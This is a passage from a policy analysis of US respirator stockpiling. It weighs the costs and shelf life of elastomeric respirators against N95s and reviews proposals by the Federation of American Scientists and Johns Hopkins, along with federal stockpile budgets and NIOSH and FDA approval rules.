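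An elastomeric respirator takes up about as much space as a large coffee mug, and a supply of them needs an estimated 1.5% of the warehouse space that the equivalent N95s would. To give 50 million workers a new N95 for each of 150 shifts, a government would need 7.5 billion N95s, which would cost $7.5 billion at $1 each. Giving each worker one elastomeric at $30 would cost $1.5 billion.

How long they last in storage is less certain. The Federation of American Scientists gives ten years for many facepieces and five for filters, the same as for a typical N95. *The Four Pillars* gives a figure of more than ten years. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads biosecurity work at Open Philanthropy and whose team developed the plan in that essay, used 20 years in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin to calculate that a $10 respirator would cost 50 cents per person per year. If the filters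 last only five years, however, each respirator would need three replacement sets over those 20 years, which at an illustrative $5 a set would raise the cost to $1.25 a year. That is still cheap, but the stockpile would need new funding every five years, which governments have often failed to provide.

The US has a poor record of stockpiling N95s. The federal government released 85 million from its stockpile in 2009, successive administrations did not replace them, and only about 12 million remained when COVID-19 arrived, according to the Heritage Foundation's *2 Presidents, 2 Books, and the Origin and Intent*. Many states then received expired respirators. States spent more than $7 billion on protective equipment, ventilators and other devices within a few months in 2020 and later threw much of the equipment away, according to PBS's *States trash masks and pandemic gear as huge stockpiles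 linger and expire*.

A sensible answer to this problem is to rotate the stockpile, sending its oldest masks to hospitals or other regular users before they expire and buying new ones to replace them. BlueDot Impact's *Respirator Stockpile Advocacy* proposes a campaign for a rotated national stockpile of either reusable respirators or the 3M Aura, a well-regarded N95, large enough to protect critical workers for six months. N95s have the advantage that hospitals use them every day and workers already know how to wear them. At the Johns Hopkins meeting, a presenter whose models favoured elastomerics still found that a well-fitted N95 gave enough protection in most scenarios, except where people shared a workspace for long periods. Few hospitals use elastomerics routinely, so one participant thought a central stockpile would have to hold all of them.

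Ordinary demand limits the size of a rotated stock, because someone has to use every mask before it expires. At the pre-COVID rate of 1.3 million a day, five years' production comes to about 2.4 billion N95s. This is a generous ceiling, because it assumes every mask is stored for its full shelf life before use. At one mask per shift, that stock would last 50 million workers 47 shifts, well short of six months, and 27 million workers 88 shifts. Rotated N95s could therefore cover outdoor workers, people who work alone and the first weeks of a shortage, but they could not protect the whole vital workforce for six months without extensive reuse.

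Elastomerics need a different schedule. Walker and colleagues recommend spreading purchases over the product's shelf life, so that manufacturers get steady orders instead of a rush followed by a shutdown. Thirty million respirators over ten years is three million a year, which would nearly double normal US sales, but manufacturers could plan for that. However, the stockpile would be only half full after five years.

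### Thirty million respirators for $500 million

*The Four Pillars* has a much faster timetable. It sets a goal of stockpiling 30 million elastomerics for the United States by the end of 2027, for less than $500 million, so that critical workers could have one within 24 hours. Thirty million is close to the simulation's central estimate of 33 million, but only about half of Gryphon Scientific's target. The stockpile would give each of 27 million workers one respirator and leave a tenth for spares and mismatched sizes.

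To stay within the budget, the average cost has to be below

$500 million / 30 million = $16.67

The essay gives a price range of $20 to $80 for an elastomeric. Thirty million would cost $600 million at $20 each, or $1.5 billion at $50, the price the Johns Hopkins center used for its proposed first purchase. The goal therefore depends on a large price cut. Snyder-Beattie spoke of aiming for $10, which would bring the cost to $300 million. *The Four Pillars* notes that some overseas manufacturers claim to sell elastomerics for less than $5. At $5, 30 million would cost $150 million.

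A bulk order could plausibly bring the price down, since the product is a moulded facepiece with straps, valves and filters. But a claimed price is little evidence of quality, and the failure rate among imported respirators in 2020 is a reason to test samples before ordering millions. The budget also has to cover warehouses, replacement filters and delivery to workplaces within a day. At $10 per respirator, about $6.67 each would be left for these costs.

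Gryphon Scientific recommended that PAPRs make up a tenth of government stockpiles, for workers who cannot wear a half-mask. Three million PAPRs at $600 each, the lowest price in *The Four Pillars*, would cost $1.8 billion, more than three times the $500 million budget for the respirator stockpile.

The deadline may be harder to meet than the price. It is about 13 months after December 2026. If deliveries started then, manufacturers would have to supply roughly 2.3 million respirators a month, about eight times estimated normal US sales of elastomerics.

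## What governments are asked to buy and require

Few philanthropists could pay for the stockpile of 58 million elastomeric respirators that Gryphon Scientific recommended. Founders Pledge argues that donors should fund advocacy instead, because governments have large health security budgets but spend little of them on the worst threats. It gave the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security $539,800 to help persuade Congress to put reusable respirators in the Strategic National Stockpile, roughly tripling the center's resources for that work. In purely financial terms, the grant would break even if it raised the chance of a $10 million purchase by 5.4 percentage points.

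Blueprint Biosecurity Action, the organisation's lobbying arm, has also hired two firms to lobby Congress. Tarplin, Downs & Young (2025) reported $60,000 in income from it for the third quarter of 2025, for work on health care preparedness and the federal budget. Cornerstone Government Affairs began representing it in February 2026. The firm's *Lobbying Registration* (2026) gives the aim as finding policy and funding opportunities "to promote respiratory protection and clean air technologies". Several of the firm's lobbyists used to work for the congressional committees that decide federal spending. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026) from April, presumably for the same client, describes similar work on spending bills in both houses. The filings don't name a specific bill or give a number of respirators, and clean air technologies probably include far-UVC, so it's unclear how much of the effort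 goes into respirators.

### One respirator per critical employee

The Federation of American Scientists made the most detailed proposals based on the blueprint, in a memo for the administration that took office in January 2025. The memo reproduces two of the blueprint's figures, and the Federation is linked to Blueprint Biosecurity through Aman Patel. The memo therefore offers little independent support for the blueprint's numbers, although its policy ideas go further than the blueprint's.

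The plan's central idea is to attach a condition to money that the government already hands out. Federal agencies, and any organisation that receives federal emergency or disaster preparedness funds, would have to keep at least one reusable respirator available for each critical employee, which they could buy with the preparedness money. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would set guidelines on which employees need a respirator, and Medicare could require hospitals to hold a stock before it pays them.

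A workplace safety rule from OSHA would cover critical employers that the funding condition missed. Dente, the respirator manufacturer who would gain from such a rule, raised a similar idea at a 2023 National Academies workshop. He argued that manufacturers and distributors cannot by themselves carry the risk of producing for a pandemic.

Buying one $30 respirator for each of the 45 million vital workers in the broad count would cost employers $1.35 billion. Over a ten-year shelf life, those purchases would average 4.5 million respirators a year, more than the estimated 3.3 million Americans buy now. The Federation hopes this demand would sustain domestic factories without the standby payments that Congress has rescinded. But orders would stay steady only if the government phased the rule in over several years.

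The Federation's cheapest proposal would apply to factories that receive federal money to make protective equipment. Each would have to store enough reusable respirators for the largest workforce it might hire in an emergency, write a plan to limit infections at work, and hold regular exercises with outside evaluation. The respirators would cost about $30,000 for a plant that might employ 1,000 people. Without them, a subsidised factory could lose its workers in the emergency it was meant for.

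The Federation also wants most of the national stockpile's new purchases of protective equipment to be reusable respirators. It wants the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to recommend them for household emergency kits and to work with professional groups that can introduce them to workers. This outreach would have to come well before an outbreak, because households that waited until an outbreak began to buy respirators would compete with employers for them.

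### How a buyer can reward better designs

A company that develops a better respirator may not find enough customers until the next pandemic. Under an advance market commitment, the government promises to buy a certain number at a certain price if someone develops a product that meets a published specification. In a simple model, a company will invest if

*s* × *Q* × (*p* − *c*) > *K*

where *s* is the chance of success, *Q* the number the government promises to buy, *p* the price, *c* the cost of making each one and *K* the cost of development. Suppose that development costs $20 million and has an even chance of success, and that each respirator sells for $30 and costs $20 to make. The government would then have to promise to buy more than 4 million. It would pay about $120 million if the design worked and nothing if it failed. With the same margin and odds, an order for 200,000 would justify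 only $1 million of development.

The Federation combines these commitments with minimum standards that rise over time. The government would publish demand forecasts and the features required of respirators in employers' stocks. When their old stock expired after five or ten years, employers would replace it with respirators that met the newer standard. An early standard might require respirators to filter exhaled air, and a later one might require a good seal without a fit test. Manufacturers would know years ahead what standards they had to meet and roughly how many respirators they could sell.

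Several companies have to be able to meet the standard, or the first to reach it could charge almost anything. Employers might also put off buying if they expected a much better model soon. A fixed deadline for the first purchase would limit the delay, and employers wouldn't have to replace usable stock if they were allowed to keep each respirator until it expires.

### What employers would pay and do

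The Federation defends its estimate of $3 per critical employee per year by pointing out that one infected employee can cost an employer $340 a day. At those prices, the respirators would pay for themselves if they prevented one lost day a year for every 113 employees, but almost all the savings would come during a pandemic. The Federation puts the chance of a pandemic at 4% to 11% over 20 years, or about 0.2% to 0.6% a year, so each respirator would have to save between 1.5 and 4.3 working days when one came, which seems achievable if the pandemic is severe.

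Fit tests and medical evaluations could change the result. An employer that provides elastomeric respirators must usually run a full respiratory protection programme, which the Federation calls costly. If testing and paperwork added an illustrative $50 per employee each year, each respirator would have to save 27 to 76 working days. The proposal is cheap only if employers can leave most of this work until an emergency. They would then have to test many people quickly or accept that some masks would leak. As a compromise, employers could train and test a small core team in advance.

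OSHA has relaxed rules in past pandemics, and the Federation asks it to announce beforehand which ones it would relax in another. OSHA is considering a narrower change that would apply all the time. In June 2026, it reopened comments on a proposal to drop some medical evaluation requirements for disposable respirators and loose-fitting PAPRs (OSHA, 2026). The proposal does not cover elastomerics, the reusable half-masks that the blueprint favours, so if OSHA adopts it unchanged, employers will find disposables easier to hand out.

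A requirement might be justified even at a higher cost, because most of the benefit goes to people other than the employer. A power company that keeps its control room staffed, for example, also protects the hospitals and households that depend on its electricity. This is an argument for public funding as well as regulation, especially for small employers.

California and New York already require hospitals to keep enough protective equipment for one to three months, and the Federation thinks that switching to reusables would probably save them money. The Federation blames slow purchasing reviews for hospitals' continued reliance on N95s. Walker and colleagues report that purchasing groups, which buy for many hospitals at once, are also an obstacle because they tend to choose cheap imports, and a hospital that buys elsewhere may face penalties or higher prices.

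The Federation compares the upkeep of these stocks to that of fire alarms, which cost $20 to $30 every ten years and need new batteries once or twice a year. Manufacturers could send reminders when filters are about to expire, and employers could pay a distributor to manage the stock. The comparison is fair on price, but workers also have to learn how to wear respirators. The Federation suggests using them during wildfire smoke or a flu outbreak, which would give workers some practice and reveal missing parts.

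A respirator can also lose its federal approval before it expires. NIOSH's *Effective Immediately* (2026) announced in March that the maker of the ElastoMaskPro, one of the Federation's examples, had asked the agency to withdraw one approval. That approval covered a single combination of facepieces and an N95 filter, so other versions may still be approved. Anyone storing the affected version would need to notice the announcement, which is another reason to have a distributor or specialist look after the stock.

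### A first purchase of 200,000

The Johns Hopkins center proposed a $10 million first purchase of 200,000 respirators, mainly for the hospital workers who would face the greatest risk in the first months. That would be enough for 0.4% of the 45 million vital workers in the broad count, or 1.2% of the 17 million in health care.

The purchase could still be useful if the government chose carefully who got the respirators. It would increase the estimated 440,000 reusable respirators in national stockpiles by nearly half. It would cover about three-quarters of the 270,000 workers needed to keep protective equipment in production, or supply about 2,900 respirators to each of the 68 hospitals that the United States has designated to treat dangerous infections. The center separately wants those hospitals to stock their own respirators.

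A small order would also help officials plan a larger one, because they would have to decide on sizes, filters and approvals and would learn what storage and delivery cost. Industry participants at the center's 2024 meeting asked for this kind of detail and for multi-year commitments. The center envisages further purchases that gradually replace the stockpile's expiring disposables, with the total based on modelling. Replacing the filters on the 279,000 elastomerics presumably left from the 2021 federal purchase may be an even cheaper first step, if the facepieces are still in good condition. At an illustrative $5 a set, the filters would cost about $1.4 million.

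To speed up production when a threat appears, the center also suggests that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) define warning signs that would trigger larger orders before a pandemic begins. If the threat faded, the stockpile would keep the extra respirators and buy fewer the next year. A false alarm would then cost little more than paying early, which should make officials less reluctant to act. The warning might still come too late for factories to produce millions of respirators.

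In April 2025 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asked Congress to provide annual funding and order a formal requirement for reusable respirators. Federal health agencies use such requirement documents to decide what the stockpile needs and how much. Without one, the case for funding respirators is weak even when the budget is generous.

### The stockpile's money in 2026

Congress gave the stockpile $1 billion for the 2026 fiscal year, up from $980 million in 2025, according to ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request*. The president asked for $938 million for 2027, though part of the drop comes from moving staff salaries to another budget line. The center's first purchase would take 1% of the 2026 budget, and the $500 million plan in *The Four Pillars* would take half.

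Reusable respirators do not appear in the government's published plans. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), released in July, itemises the stockpile's spending from 2025 to 2029, with lines for anthrax, smallpox, Ebola, nerve agents and radiation, but none for respirators or other protective equipment. The closest is $188 million over five years for unspecified "ancillary" supplies. Money for storing existing respirators may fall under general upkeep, and Congress could still add a purchase. But the Federation's rule that most new purchases of protective equipment should be reusable would have no effect if the stockpile bought no such equipment.

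The plan gives priority to products that have no commercial market, and ASPR has a good reason for that. If the government stops buying a smallpox treatment, the manufacturer may stop making it, and the public would then lose what it spent on development. Respirator manufacturers have other customers, so they will survive without the stockpile. But those customers buy far too few elastomeric respirators to support the production that a severe pandemic would require, so the existence of a commercial market is a poor reason to exclude respirators altogether.

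Competition for funds is severe. ASPR estimates that the stockpile needs $2.05 billion in 2027, more than twice what the president requested, and even the larger sum would not meet all its existing requirements. The Alliance for Biosecurity (2026), an industry group, is lobbying for more money for vaccines, drugs and other medical countermeasures. Prashant Yadav of the Council on Foreign Relations said in CIDRAP's news report *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* that split responsibilities and poor coordination prevent the government from setting clear priorities. Given this competition, $10 million for respirators looks much easier to win than $500 million.

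The administration is also shifting responsibility to the states. After a March 2025 executive order, ASPR began helping them set up their own stockpiles, which could include reusable respirators. However, participants at the Johns Hopkins meeting said that ASPR had little information about what states held, and that preparedness varied widely among states.

Cuts to preparedness funding could weaken the Federation's main proposal too. The president's 2027 request would end the Hospital Preparedness Program, including $240 million in agreements that help fund health care readiness. The federal government would then have no such grants to attach conditions to. It could still reach employers through Medicare payments or an OSHA rule, but both would probably meet more resistance because neither comes with money for the respirators.

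The Federation relied on the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy to set the standards and coordinate the agencies. Such an office depends heavily on each president's interest in it. Medicare and FEMA could impose conditions without the office, but hospitals and power companies might then face different specifications, which would divide the market that the Federation wants to create. The stockpile's future is also debated. A biodefence report reposted by The Republic of Agora (2026) recommended keeping both ASPR and the stockpile.

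### Who approves the respirators

Any stockpile of approved respirators depends on NIOSH, which nearly stopped working in 2025. On 1 April the government dismissed about 90% of NIOSH's staff (Johnson 2025, *NIOSH Approval of Respirators Alive and Well (After a Close Call)*). The respirator laboratory was processing around 100 applications at the time, and approval work stopped for six weeks. After a campaign by manufacturers, unions and professional bodies, the government reinstated 328 employees in May. For a while the laboratory could review applications but not test products. By September it was certifying all kinds of respirators again, but had lost its research role.

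NIOSH approved 142 new respirators in the first half of 2026 (NIOSH, 2026). Of these, 87 were breathing sets that carry their own air supply or combine one with an air line, 43 were in the class that includes both N95s and particulate-filtering elastomerics, and 11 were PAPRs. The laboratory made 1,776 approval decisions from 2021 to 2023, or nearly 300 every six months, but not on the same basis as the count of new approvals, so comparing the two does not show how much capacity it has lost.

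The loss of research may matter more for the next generation of respirators. Walker and colleagues wanted Congress to fund NIOSH research and university centres of excellence for protective equipment. At a 2026 National Academies workshop, Herek Clack of the University of Michigan said such centres still did not exist. ASPR's July plan mentions a comprehensive research and testing programme for respirators at the CDC, NIOSH's parent agency. But it shows NIOSH's share of the budget staying at $23 million a year until 2027 and rising to $35 million only in 2029, if Congress provides the money.

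NIOSH's pending rules would do little for elastomerics. AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists, reported in July in *Final Rules on Tests, Standards for NIOSH-Approved Respirators Scheduled for This Year* (2026) that the government planned to complete two of them by the end of the year. One would make permanent a class of PAPRs that can be smaller and lighter, which could help workers who cannot wear a half-mask. The other covers units that combine a filter with a self-contained air supply, mostly for soldiers, police and some industrial workers.

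The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed a more useful change. Hospitals often need equipment that both the FDA and NIOSH have cleared, and in 2024 they could use new kinds of reusable respirator only under an emergency authorisation. The Johns Hopkins center asked for full approval of existing elastomerics and a single application to both agencies. The FDA's *Compliance Policy Regarding Premarket and Other Requirements*, a draft issued in April 2026, covers elastomerics and PAPRs as well as N95s. The FDA Group's *Guidance Breakdown*, a consultancy's summary, describes it as a proposal to relax the requirements that manufacturers must meet before selling NIOSH-approved respirators for health care. If the FDA adopts it, hospitals may find it easier to use elastomerics every day, and a national stockpile would then have regular users for its older stock.
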